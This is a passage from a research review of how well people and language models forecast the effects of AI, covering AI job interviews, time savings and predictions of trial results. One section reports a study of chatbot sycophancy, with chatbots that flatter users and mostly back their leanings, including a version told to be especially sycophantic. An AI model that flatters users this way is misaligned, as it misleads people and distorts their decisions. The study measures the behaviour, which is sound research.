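One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI collected more useful information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. *Better Together* (2025), another randomized study of AI interviews, describes a related benefit for technical jobs. In one of its experiments, about 21% of the people who completed the AI interview received the lowest possible rating in a required skill they had listed on their résumé. That study did not measure retention, so it cannot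 confirm PSG's retention result.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) report the experiment in *Voice AI and Job Interviews*. They registered it, including its main outcomes, on 6 March, just before it began. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the study was complete.

### What the recruiters predicted

PSG surveyed its recruiters after the experiment had ended, and 173 of them completed the survey. It asked them to think of all the firm's interviews from March to June 2025 and to compare those led by AI with those led by people:

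| Forecast for AI interviews | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of job offers | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% |

In addition, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

Only 15% of the recruiters correctly predicted more offers, but those who predicted no difference were not far off. Recruiters who expected a difference were told that 85 out of 1,000 candidates got an offer after a human interview, and were asked how many would get one after an AI interview. A 12% increase would make the correct answer about 95, so a recruiter who expected no difference was wrong by about ten candidates in a thousand. Recruiters would have struggled to notice such a difference in their own work, because half of those in the experiment were assigned 121 applications or fewer. That makes "equal" an understandable answer, but it does not explain why more than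 twice as many recruiters expected fewer offers as expected more.

The forecast about quality is harder to score because the survey did not define quality. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores than their own (2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale), but these scores rate how well the applicant did. About 42% of the AI's interviews covered at least eight topics and came to a natural end with an engaged applicant, compared with 39% of the recruiters' interviews. But the AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. A recruiter who cared most about reliability or natural conversation could reasonably have called the AI's interviews worse.

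#### Forecasts by people who had made the decisions

Of the 173 recruiters, 98 had evaluated applicants in the experiment, and together they had evaluated 82% of all its applicants. They did not know the overall result, but it was the sum of decisions that they and their colleagues had already made, so their predictions were not really advance forecasts.

Jabarian and Henkel found that 69% of the 61 recruiters with at least 25 applications from each arm made offers to a larger share of the applicants assigned to the AI. Some of the recruiters who predicted fewer offers after AI interviews had therefore probably made offers to a larger share of the AI group themselves. METR's developers also misjudged AI's effect on their own work, but their after-the-fact estimates were too optimistic.

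The survey has other weaknesses as a test of forecasting. Jabarian and Henkel did not preregister it. They also told the recruiters that there were "no right or wrong answers", although predictions can be right or wrong, and gave them little reason to think hard about the numbers.

#### Which retention rate to compare

The recruiters' forecasts of retention look worse than they were if one compares them with the 17% increase. That figure counts everyone who applied, so it rises whenever more people get offers. The survey asked only about candidates who had received an offer, and whether those interviewed by AI would stay in their jobs for a longer or shorter time. The result depends heavily on which group one looks at:

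| Share still employed after a month | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Of people who received an offer | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Of people who accepted an offer | 56.5% | 60.1% |
| Of people who started the job | 82.0% | 81.9% |

The first and third rows are Jabarian and Henkel's figures, and the other two are calculated from their counts. The difference is significant among people who accepted an offer (p = 0.036) but not among those who received one (p ≈ 0.12), which is the group the survey question covered.

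Among people who started work, those interviewed by AI and those interviewed by humans were equally likely to stay for 30 days. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, states that AI-interviewed people who accepted an offer and started work were 6% more likely to stay that long, but the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. The AI's advantage came from more people receiving offers and more of them starting work.

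The 39% of recruiters who predicted equal retention were therefore roughly right, at least for the first month. The data don't support the 48% who predicted lower retention, but their predictions were off by much less than 17%.

### Self-interest and unfamiliarity

The recruiters were judging an AI interviewer that did part of their job, and they had reason to worry about it. In the same survey, 68% said that AI would have a major impact on them over the next 20 years, and only 12% expected this impact to be mostly good. In a similar survey of applicants, 47% expected AI to help them at work more than it hurt. Applicants were also more willing to use the AI, and 78% of those who could choose their interviewer chose it, probably partly because it was available at any hour.

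Such worries don't obviously make people underestimate AI. A recruiter who fears being replaced has some reason to think the AI is good at interviewing. But recruiters may also fear that firms will use a worse interviewer because it is cheaper, or may be reluctant to tell their employer that a machine does their work well. The recruiters' answers fit any of these explanations.

Unfamiliarity with the AI cannot explain most of the pessimism about quality. PSG had tried out the AI for several weeks before the experiment, and 133 of the 173 recruiters had evaluated at least some of its interviews. About 106 recruiters expected lower quality. Even if they included all 40 who had never evaluated an AI interview, about half of the other 133 also expected lower quality. Unfamiliarity could explain more of the pessimism about offers. About 62 recruiters expected fewer offers, and if they included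 all 40 without experience of AI interviews, only 17% of the experienced recruiters expected fewer.

Experience may have made some recruiters more pessimistic. About one AI interview in eight ended in a technical failure or a refusal to talk to an AI, and such interviews are easy to remember. The AI's interviews may also have been more work to review, since the recruiters had not been present. A forecast that AI would make hiring slower might well have been correct. Among people hired after remote interviews, the median time from first contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a recruiter. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.062).

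PSG's survey could provide a first test of these explanations because it recorded each person's forecasts, experience with AI interviews and expectations about AI at work. If self-interest caused the pessimism, recruiters who expected AI to harm them should have made lower forecasts than equally experienced colleagues who did not. But the same pattern could appear if a low opinion of AI led recruiters to expect harm from it.

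Forecasts from people with nothing at stake would be better evidence. In METR's trial, the outside experts were even more optimistic than the developers. If economists had read a description of PSG's experiment and been as pessimistic as the recruiters, self-interest would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also pay a random half of the recruiters for accurate answers, to see whether that makes them less pessimistic. They could test for unfamiliarity by surveying recruiters before any of them had seen an AI interview and again a few months later.

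### Expert forecasts about flattering AI advice

Few randomized trials of generative AI seem to have recorded forecasts, even though researchers have run such trials in tutoring, business advice, writing and customer support. Researchers can collect predictions of their results on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website whose *SSPP Archive* lists more than 100 closed surveys. Only one has AI in its title, but others may also involve AI.

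That one survey was about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Many researchers worry that sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this on 1,510 Americans in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. For some conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be especially sycophantic.

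The outcome measure was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. In the example with the stranger, this was the gap between those who had leaned towards giving a lot and those who had leaned towards giving little. If AI reinforces people's first inclinations, the gap should grow.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. But conversations with it reduced the gap by about a fifth, or 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without AI. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in many of them the change could be due to chance.

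Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict this effect. Of the 249, 82.3% expected the gap to grow, and only 10% expected it to shrink by as much as it did or more. For this comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann used a slightly different measure that matched the survey's wording. The gap shrank by 0.13 standard deviations on that measure. Senior and junior researchers predicted about equally badly, as did economists and computer scientists.

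These were advance forecasts, although the survey opened three weeks after the last participant had finished the experiment. The survey, listed on the platform as *AI sycophnacy and decision-making* (2026), ran from 9 to 15 April. Unlike the recruiters, the experts had not taken part in the experiment and had a small incentive to be accurate, because a lottery paid some of those whose forecasts were close enough.

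The survey may have made the experts too pessimistic, because it defined sycophancy and asked whether the chatbot would show it before asking about the effect on choices. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the error might have been smaller if they had not drawn attention to sycophancy. The wording alone is less likely to explain why more than four-fifths of the experts got the direction of the effect wrong.

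Nearly 85% of the experts correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. They were also right that sycophancy pushes choices apart, since the especially sycophantic version hardly reduced the gap. But most of them missed that the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information, and that people could allow for the flattery. The gap shrank more when the chatbot mentioned more facts, and among people who used AI at least once a week. Most of the few experts who correctly predicted a smaller gap seem to have had the wrong reason. About three-quarters of them thought that sycophancy would backfire, so that more of it would shrink the gap further.

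A smaller gap is not necessarily a benefit, because some tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, have no correct answer. In the tasks that do have one, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, which is uplift in the usual sense. The experts were too pessimistic about AI advice, but they did not directly underestimate uplift, because they had predicted the effect on the gap rather than on accuracy.

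## Why people misjudge the time AI saves them

PSG's recruiters expected too little of an AI that did part of their job. People can also overestimate how much time AI will save them in their own work, even on a task as small as adding 27 and 56. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of such tasks with 2,691 people in the United States. In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5.

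### Predicted and actual times on simple tasks

Yu and colleagues wrote easy and difficult versions of 12 tasks, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. Other tasks included writing a thank-you message, summarising a short story and finding a spelling mistake. Even the difficult versions took less than five minutes.

In the second study, 600 people read the tasks and, without doing them, predicted how long each would take them alone and with help. Some imagined help from AI, and the rest imagined help from another participant. A second sample of 1,001 people, including 307 from the first, did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which they had to use at least once per task. A hidden timer recorded how long they took. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers, so people who rushed did not lower the average times.

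| Seconds per task | Predicted | Actual | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 | 93.7 | 5.3 |
| Working with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 | 42.9 |
| Time saved | 55.7 | 7.5 | 48.2 |

Almost 90% of the error in people's estimates of the time saved came from underestimating how long the work would take with AI. They expected it to take half as long as it did. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

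People predicted their time for working alone accurately, which helps to narrow down why they underestimated their time with AI. If people were bad at judging seconds, if they forgot to count the time for reading the instructions, or if a few very slow participants had raised the averages, the predictions for working alone should also have been too low. Their accuracy is partly luck, since people overestimated their unaided time for some kinds of task, such as writing short texts, by about 22 seconds. But none of these errors was nearly as large, relative to the time needed, as the error for working with AI.

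People also expected AI to help about as much with easy tasks as with difficult ones. Yu and colleagues give some of the figures below, and the rest follow from their averages if easy and difficult tasks were equally common in the data:

| Seconds per task | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, predicted | 69 | 129 |
| Alone, actual | 60 | 127 |
| With AI, predicted | 31 | 56 |
| With AI, actual | 70 | 102 |
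| Predicted saving | 38 (55%) | 73 (57%) |
| Actual saving | −10 (−17%) | 25 (20%) |

People predicted that AI would cut the time by a little more than half for both easy and difficult tasks. With AI, the easy tasks took 17% longer and the difficult ones took 20% less time. AI saved a detectable amount of time on six of the 24 tasks, mostly ones that involved writing or handling a longer text. The largest saving was 89 seconds, for a five-sentence product review. People were slower with AI on five tasks, including naming the colour you get by mixing black and white, which took 35 seconds longer.

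The developers in METR's trial also seem to have known roughly how long their work took without AI but underestimated how long it would take with it. Becker and colleagues report that tasks took two hours on average and that the raw average time was 34% higher in the AI arm. These figures imply that tasks without AI took about 100 minutes, close to the 106 minutes the developers had forecast. Tasks with AI took about 135 minutes, while the developers had forecast 87.

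### Which parts of the time people leave out

Yu and colleagues found that people using AI took an average of 48.7 seconds to write their prompts and 37.6 seconds to deal with the answers, which included reading them and entering a final answer. These two parts add up to the whole 86 seconds, so the wait for the chatbot must have been very short. A companion study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found an average wait of 2.9 seconds.

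The researchers did not ask anyone to predict the parts separately, but people must have underestimated the time for the prompt, because they predicted 43.3 seconds for the whole task and the prompt alone took longer than that. If they predicted the time to read the answer correctly, they allowed only six seconds for the prompt.

Perhaps people imagined pasting the task into the chatbot when they predicted how long it would take. They did copy 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions. But even the tasks with copied prompts took 66 seconds on average, 23 seconds longer than people had predicted. Tasks with other prompts took 102 seconds, though copying may save less time than these averages suggest, because people chose when to copy.

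People may forget that using a chatbot adds a roughly fixed amount of time to a task, for example to decide what to ask and type it. They underestimated the time with AI by 39 seconds on easy tasks and 47 seconds on difficult ones, a small difference given that the difficult tasks took much longer. A fixed amount of added time would also explain why AI slowed people down on easy tasks, where there was little time to save. The error varied by type of task, from 27 seconds for writing short texts to 65 seconds for processing information, such as summarising a story. In the companion study, writing the prompt took 33 seconds longer than dealing with the answer on information-processing tasks. So the error was largest where prompts took up an especially large share of the time, although four types of task are too few to prove a connection.

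People can also forget how long it takes to understand an answer. One task in the companion study was to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example, using statements about a pot of water on a stove. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took almost two minutes longer with it. The chatbot's answers tended to be long and hard to follow, and people spent nearly two minutes more on them than on writing their prompts.

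A newer model might have given clearer answers to the logic problem, but it would probably have made little difference on the easy tasks, because GPT-4o could already add 27 and 56 and people spent nearly all their time reading, thinking and typing.

#### Help from another person

People expect help from another person to save much less time than help from AI. Those who imagined help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent, predicted that it would cut the time from 94 seconds to 83.2, a saving of about 11 seconds and a fifth of what people expected from AI. They may have allowed for the time it takes to explain a task to someone, which people seem to forget when the helper is a chatbot.

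The companion paper concludes that people do not have the same bias about human help. The data don't establish this, because the researchers never timed anyone working with another person, so the predictions for human help could also be wrong. Those predictions do show that people weren't assuming any capable helper would halve the time.

### What people learn from using AI

Beliefs about time matter because people act on them. In the third study, many participants who used AI said they did so because it was faster, and many who didn't use it said working alone was faster. In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of all tasks and 38% of the easy ones. Yu and colleagues had earlier asked the prediction sample how they would prefer to do the tasks, and that sample chose AI for only 33% of all tasks and 20% of the easy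 ones.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. However, they asked people for a preference rather than a forecast, and having a chatbot on the same page may have encouraged people to try it. One participant in the third study explained, "I used AI because it was there." In the first study, people who used AI were not detectably faster than those who worked alone, though this comparison is weaker than the one in the second study because people chose whether to use AI.

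The third study tested, on 592 people, whether using AI makes people judge it more accurately, as it should if they misjudge it because it is new to them. Some people first did two tasks with AI, some did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone used AI about as often as the control group, so the difference came from the other group's earlier use of AI.

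At the end, the participants rated how much they agreed that the tasks were faster to do alone. Most agreed, and on average they were right. But people who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. So a few minutes of using AI weakened a correct belief. Even those who started with easy tasks, on which AI usually slows people down, went on to use it more, so they hadn't simply learned from difficult tasks that AI saves time.

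This is a small effect on a rating, measured within a single session, and participants did not estimate times. Some may have kept using AI out of habit and then justified their choice by saying it was fast. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not last and that inertia could explain it.

The developers in METR's trial used AI for much longer without noticing that it was slowing them down. Their estimate of the time it saved hardly changed, from 24% before the work to 20% afterwards.

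In the laboratory trial, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two groups rated their effort and frustration similarly, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the users were disappointed with AI itself rather than with the difficulty of the tasks. People who were struggling without AI could keep imagining that it would have solved their problems, since they had no chance to find out.

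The AI users did not necessarily become more accurate. AI probably helped them grow cells about six days sooner, so some may have come to underestimate it. Hong and colleagues don't compare the participants' beliefs with the measured effects, and they asked the two groups different questions because only the users could say whether AI had helped.

The three studies' results may differ because people got different feedback. A novice whose cells died, or whose DNA had the wrong sequence, could see that AI's advice hadn't been good enough. Someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot can see that it worked, but not that they could have finished ten seconds sooner alone. The developers were in a similar position, since they did each task only one way. People may therefore learn from experience whether AI's answers are any good, but not how much time they spend getting them.

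This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their participants, their length and what they asked. A study could test it by showing people their own times with and without AI on similar tasks, then asking them for new predictions. The companion study suggests that ordinary use is not enough to make predictions accurate, since frequent AI users had no more accurate expectations than people who rarely used it. This also counts against another explanation from Yu and colleagues, that people predict short times because they find it hard to picture themselves working with a new technology. If that were the reason, frequent users should have made better predictions.

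### Less effort, forgotten checking and memorable successes

People may also mistake less effort for less time. AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, but reduced time on only six. On a seven-point scale, people who did the simple tasks alone rated their effort at 2.36 on average, and people who used AI rated theirs at 1.74. The prediction sample had expected almost exactly that rating with AI, 1.76, but may have wrongly concluded that easy work would also be quick.

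Two findings give this explanation some indirect support. People who said they disliked thinking hard expected AI to save them more time, by about five seconds for each point on a five-point scale. In the laboratory trial, where AI did not make the work feel easier, people who used it came away with a lower opinion of it. But Yu and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility. They don't report whether the people who expected AI to save the most effort also expected it to save the most time, which would be a more direct test.

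One developer in METR's trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. People can like a tool without believing that it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour.

People may also forget the time they spend checking and correcting what AI produces. In the screen recordings from METR's trial, checking, cleaning up and waiting took about 13% of the developers' time with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, METR's estimate implies that it would take 119 minutes with AI, including about 15 minutes of checking, cleaning up and waiting. A developer who left out those 15 minutes but predicted everything else correctly would have forecast 104 minutes, whereas the actual forecast was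 76. Forgetting this time could therefore explain about a third of the error, though the recordings cover only some of the tasks and may not capture every correction.

The developers knew that AI's code needed checking. In METR's survey, 75% said they read every line of it, and all of them said they had to modify it. Programmers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also described hidden costs, such as repeated prompting and time lost to wrong output. If people misjudge the time saved partly because they forget about checking, they must be leaving out costs they could easily name if asked. Researchers could test this by asking some people for one overall prediction and others for separate predictions of the time for prompting, reading and correcting. Nobody seems to have done this in a trial of AI.

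People may also remember best the times when AI helped most. A developer who once saved an afternoon with AI might expect similar savings on tasks where it helps little. This would fit the finding that people expected AI to cut the time by more than half on both easy and difficult tasks, as if they were applying a general impression to all of them. But there is no direct evidence for this explanation yet, because none of these studies recorded what people remembered. Developers also told METR about AI's failures as well as its successes.

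Some of the optimism in surveys may come from how the questions are worded. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, finds more neutral and negative results in studies that measured productivity objectively than in studies that asked people about it. According to the review, a positively worded question can hide harm. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI made them faster, those it slowed down and those it didn't affect can only disagree. This cannot explain the developers' answers in METR's trial, where they could report a slowdown.

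## How well people and AI models predict randomized trials in general

People overestimated how much AI would help with coding, laboratory work and simple everyday tasks. Forecasters also overestimate the effects of text messages about flu vaccines and programs to get people to the gym, so some of the error in forecasts of AI trials may not be specific to AI.

### What 100 forecasting projects found

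The largest record of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected the predictions about sycophantic chatbots. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. These drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), a survey that asked people to predict the analysis's findings, counts about 34,000 forecasts with a known outcome.

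The forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the result. Both can be true. Suppose three programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and forecasters predict 4, 8 and 12. The forecasts correlate perfectly with the results, but each is four times too high. A school could use them to pick the best programme, but might waste money if it used them to decide whether that programme was worth its cost. METR's developers had a similar mix of skill and error.

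Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in a trial's field made no difference. A paid panel of regular forecasters was more accurate than the rest, though people who had answered many surveys were not more accurate in general. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, which allowed DellaVigna and Vivalt to identify a group of "superforecasters" among the platform's users.

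It is therefore not very unusual that the virologists predicted the laboratory trial less accurately than the superforecasters did. A forecaster needs to know both how to grow a virus and how large the effects in trials tend to be, and these are different kinds of knowledge.

Confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt (2025) notes that most earlier research had found otherwise, and attributes the result to overconfident individuals, whom the platform could follow across studies. High confidence may be mostly a trait of certain people rather than a sign that a question is easy. If so, giving more weight to confident answers would probably make a survey's average less accurate.

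#### Averaging many forecasts

An average of many forecasts is usually much more accurate than a single one. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. *Predicting experimental results* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the average forecasts and the results, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the experts.

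It is possible for nearly everyone to do worse than the average because some people guess too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancel. For squared errors, the relationship is exact:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

If the true effect is 5 and three people predict 10, 20 and 30, their squared errors are 25, 225 and 625, or 292 on average. Their average forecast of 20 has a squared error of 225. The difference of 67 is the variance, which measures how much the three people disagree. Averaging removes that part of the error but leaves the 225, because all three guessed too high. The machine learning experts who forecast the result of METR's coding trial also all guessed too high. None of them predicted a slowdown, so adding more people like them would not have made the average forecast a slowdown.

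Averaging forecasts also helps people choose between policies. The Living Library's *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* summarises a study in which 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect. The average of 30 experts identified the better policy 86% of the time, and ten experts were enough for most of the improvement. The World Bank reports a median of 79 forecasts per completed project on the prediction platform, so most projects have enough forecasters to benefit from averaging.

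The results are less encouraging in *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a broader collection of 104 papers with forecasts from more than 41,000 people. In comparisons between pairs of policies, only some ways of combining the forecasts beat a random guess. The studies' results also differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero.

They give an example in which economists missed a large effect. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many came back:

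| | No money | $13 | $94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Actual return rate | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for the wallets with the most money exactly. But they expected money to make almost no difference, when it actually raised the return rate by 27 percentage points. Like the virologists, they made their largest error in predicting what people would do without the intervention, which here meant how often they would return wallets without money.

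### Behavioral scientists and simple rules

A forecaster who knew nothing about the trials could predict no effect every time. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared rules of this kind with the forecasts of 640 professionals in five studies. Three of the studies concerned nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence behaviour. One tested 53 ways to get members of a gym chain to exercise more, another tested 22 text messages about flu vaccines, and the third collected 126 trials from two American government advisory teams.

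| | Average forecast | Average result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| Increase in the target behaviour, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

The forecasters expected the average gym nudge to produce five extra visits every two weeks, but it produced about one every six weeks. Bowen found that they significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 nudges.

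Predicting zero beat the professionals in all three studies. This comparison is a little hard on them, because Bowen scored individuals rather than their average. But the average could not have beaten zero either. However well averaging cancels individual errors, it leaves at least the square of the overestimate that the group shares. Here is that minimum, calculated from Bowen's figures:

| Mean squared error | Individual forecasters | Always predicting zero | Average forecast, at least |
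|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 6.02 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Flu vaccinations | 64.24 | 4.80 | 5.8 |
| 126 nudge trials | 54.59 | 7.48 | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the error in forecasts of gym visits came from optimism that the forecasters shared, while most of the error for flu vaccinations came from disagreement among them. Averaging the flu vaccination forecasts would therefore have reduced the error a great deal. For those forecasts, the comparison with zero is close and the size of the shared overestimate is quite uncertain.

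Bowen used different simple rules for the other two studies. Psychologists gave published findings an average 54% chance of holding up when other researchers repeated the experiments, and about 32% did. They would have scored better by answering 50% every time. In the typing experiment, the economists had seen the results for three levels of pay before they predicted the rest. Bowen drew straight lines between those three results, ignoring psychological effects such as people's impatience when payment is delayed. The lines did at least as well as the economists' individual forecasts, although the average of those forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results.

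Experienced forecasters were only a little more accurate, if at all. Those who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 points for those who had run none, but the difference could be due to chance.

Bowen acknowledges that these were probably unusually hard predictions, since researchers rarely run a trial when the answer is obvious. Zero is also an especially good guess for nudges, which are cheap and weak. One might expect it to do badly for a technology as powerful as AI, but it would have beaten the forecasters in three of the AI studies:

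| | Average or median forecast | Error of the forecast | Error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' working time (machine learning experts) | 38% less | 57 points | 19 points |
| Novices' success in the laboratory (all forecasters) | 15 points more | 16.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Time saved on simple tasks | 55.7 seconds | 48.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

In these studies, the forecasters' beliefs about AI made their predictions less accurate than a prediction of no effect would have been. This does not mean that AI has no effect, since predicting zero would also have missed the extra job offers after PSG's AI interviews.

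### Why people expect too much

Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behaviour. One of the gym nudges was to tell people they were "gritty". Someone reading about this nudge thinks about grit, but whether a gym member exercises over the next four weeks also depends on work, weather, mood and illness. No experiment has tested this explanation for Bowen's forecasters. It would also fit the errors on simple tasks, where people seem to have overlooked the time spent typing and reading.

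Published results also make effects seem larger than they usually are. Suppose a programme's true effect is 5 percentage points and a small trial measures it with a standard error of 5 points. The estimate has to reach about 9.8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published positive estimate will be at least about twice the true effect, even if all the researchers are honest. After a large effort in 2026 to repeat published social science studies, one participant suggested in *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that halving estimated effects would be a reasonable rule for readers. Forecasters who have learned from published results without such a correction will tend to predict effects that are too large.

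Forecasters also often forget that many people will not take up what a trial offers. If a programme raises exam scores by 8 points for those who attend but only a quarter of pupils attend, the average effect on everyone offered a place is 2 points. Researchers usually report the smaller figure.

An experiment with 280 academics and policy researchers in the United States and Pakistan shows how hard it is to correct forecasters' optimism. They predicted the results of a trial in which Pakistani provincial politicians sent voters recorded phone messages, sometimes with a question to answer on the keypad. Neither a pilot nor the full trial found that the calls improved voters' opinion of their politicians. The average forecasts were often more than five times the effects in the full trial, and the forecasters remained too optimistic even after they learned that the pilot had found no improvement.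 Asking a random subset of them to first predict how many voters would answer made no detectable difference to the effects they predicted.

The pilot's results lowered forecasts of how many people would answer the question, by 8 percentage points on average. Forecasters who said they knew little about this area of research lowered theirs by 16 points, while those who said they knew it well did not lower theirs. The comparison relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge, but it fits the finding that expertise in a field does not improve forecasts. People who choose to study an intervention may also hope that it works.

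Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing effect size*, recommend thinking about how effects differ among people before settling on an average. The same approach would suit an AI trial. Suppose that a forecaster expects AI to halve the time for a fifth of a developer's tasks, make no difference to half of them, and add 10% to the remaining 30%. If the tasks are equally long, the average is:

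0.2 × (−50%) + 0.5 × 0% + 0.3 × 10% = −7%

A forecaster who thinks only of the tasks where AI shines would predict a saving closer to 50%.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models have read far more trials than any person, though the published results they read are inflated. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well they predict results they cannot have seen. Researchers often publicly register a description of a trial before they have the results. Vivalt collected such descriptions for studies, nearly all randomized, whose results first came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models read the descriptions without internet access and predicted the size of each effect and a range for it.

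The final sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the most recent training data, so Vivalt could test it only on results from May 2026 onwards, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

#### How large the errors were

Trials measure different outcomes, so Vivalt expressed effects and errors in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) describes how much individuals typically differ on an outcome. If pupils' scores on a test have an SD of 15 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), so it is 30 percentage points when 10% of people succeed and 50 points when half do.

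| Results from May 2026 onwards | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Predicting the average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always predicting zero | | | 0.040 |

Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would be 0.8 points on the pupils' test. Its average error is almost twice as large because it was far off for a few papers. Its squared error is about half that of always predicting zero, the rule that beat Bowen's behavioral scientists. The advantage is smaller if every question, rather than every paper, counts equally, at 0.016 against 0.026.

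Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the trials' results, which no forecast could predict. For the trials with known standard errors, Vivalt subtracted the expected size of this variation. Astra's squared error then falls to 0.015, compared with 0.038 for predicting zero.

The laboratory trial's forecasters had a much larger error. They overestimated AI's help by 16.4 percentage points, or 0.66 SD, which is 12 times Astra's median error. (One SD is 24.8 points, because 6.6% of novices in the control arm succeeded.) These errors don't compare people and models directly, because Astra never predicted the laboratory trial in advance and many of its own questions concerned small effects. The trial's result was also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.17 SD.

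Vivalt also did not ask people to predict the same 36 papers. Models did better than zero on one set of trials and behavioral scientists did worse on another, which could be partly because one set was easier to predict. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* cites more direct research, which suggests that models predict survey experiments "no worse than human forecasters". The tournament will score computer models on trials with unpublished results. Its pilot offers $500,000 in prizes, and the first round opens in December 2026.

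#### Calibration

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still exaggerate differences between trials. To check this, Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and results:

result = a + b × forecast

The number b is the calibration slope. With a slope of 1, a forecast that is 0.10 SD higher goes with a result that is 0.10 SD higher on average. With a slope of 0.9, the result is only 0.09 SD higher, so the forecasts are slightly too spread out. For results from May onwards, the slope was 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 0.86 for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, so these models needed only a small correction. Individual forecasts can still be far off when the slope is near 1, because results can be scattered widely around the line.

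The models also gave useful ranges, each meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, at 65%. The models tended to make larger errors on questions where they gave wider ranges. On the prediction platform, by contrast, more confident people tended to be less accurate, although that finding compares people rather than questions.

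#### Doubts about the test

The models might have seen some results despite the dates. Vivalt excluded papers with any earlier public trace of their findings and asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers but none from those in the sample. They still predicted more accurately than the average of the other papers did when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best.

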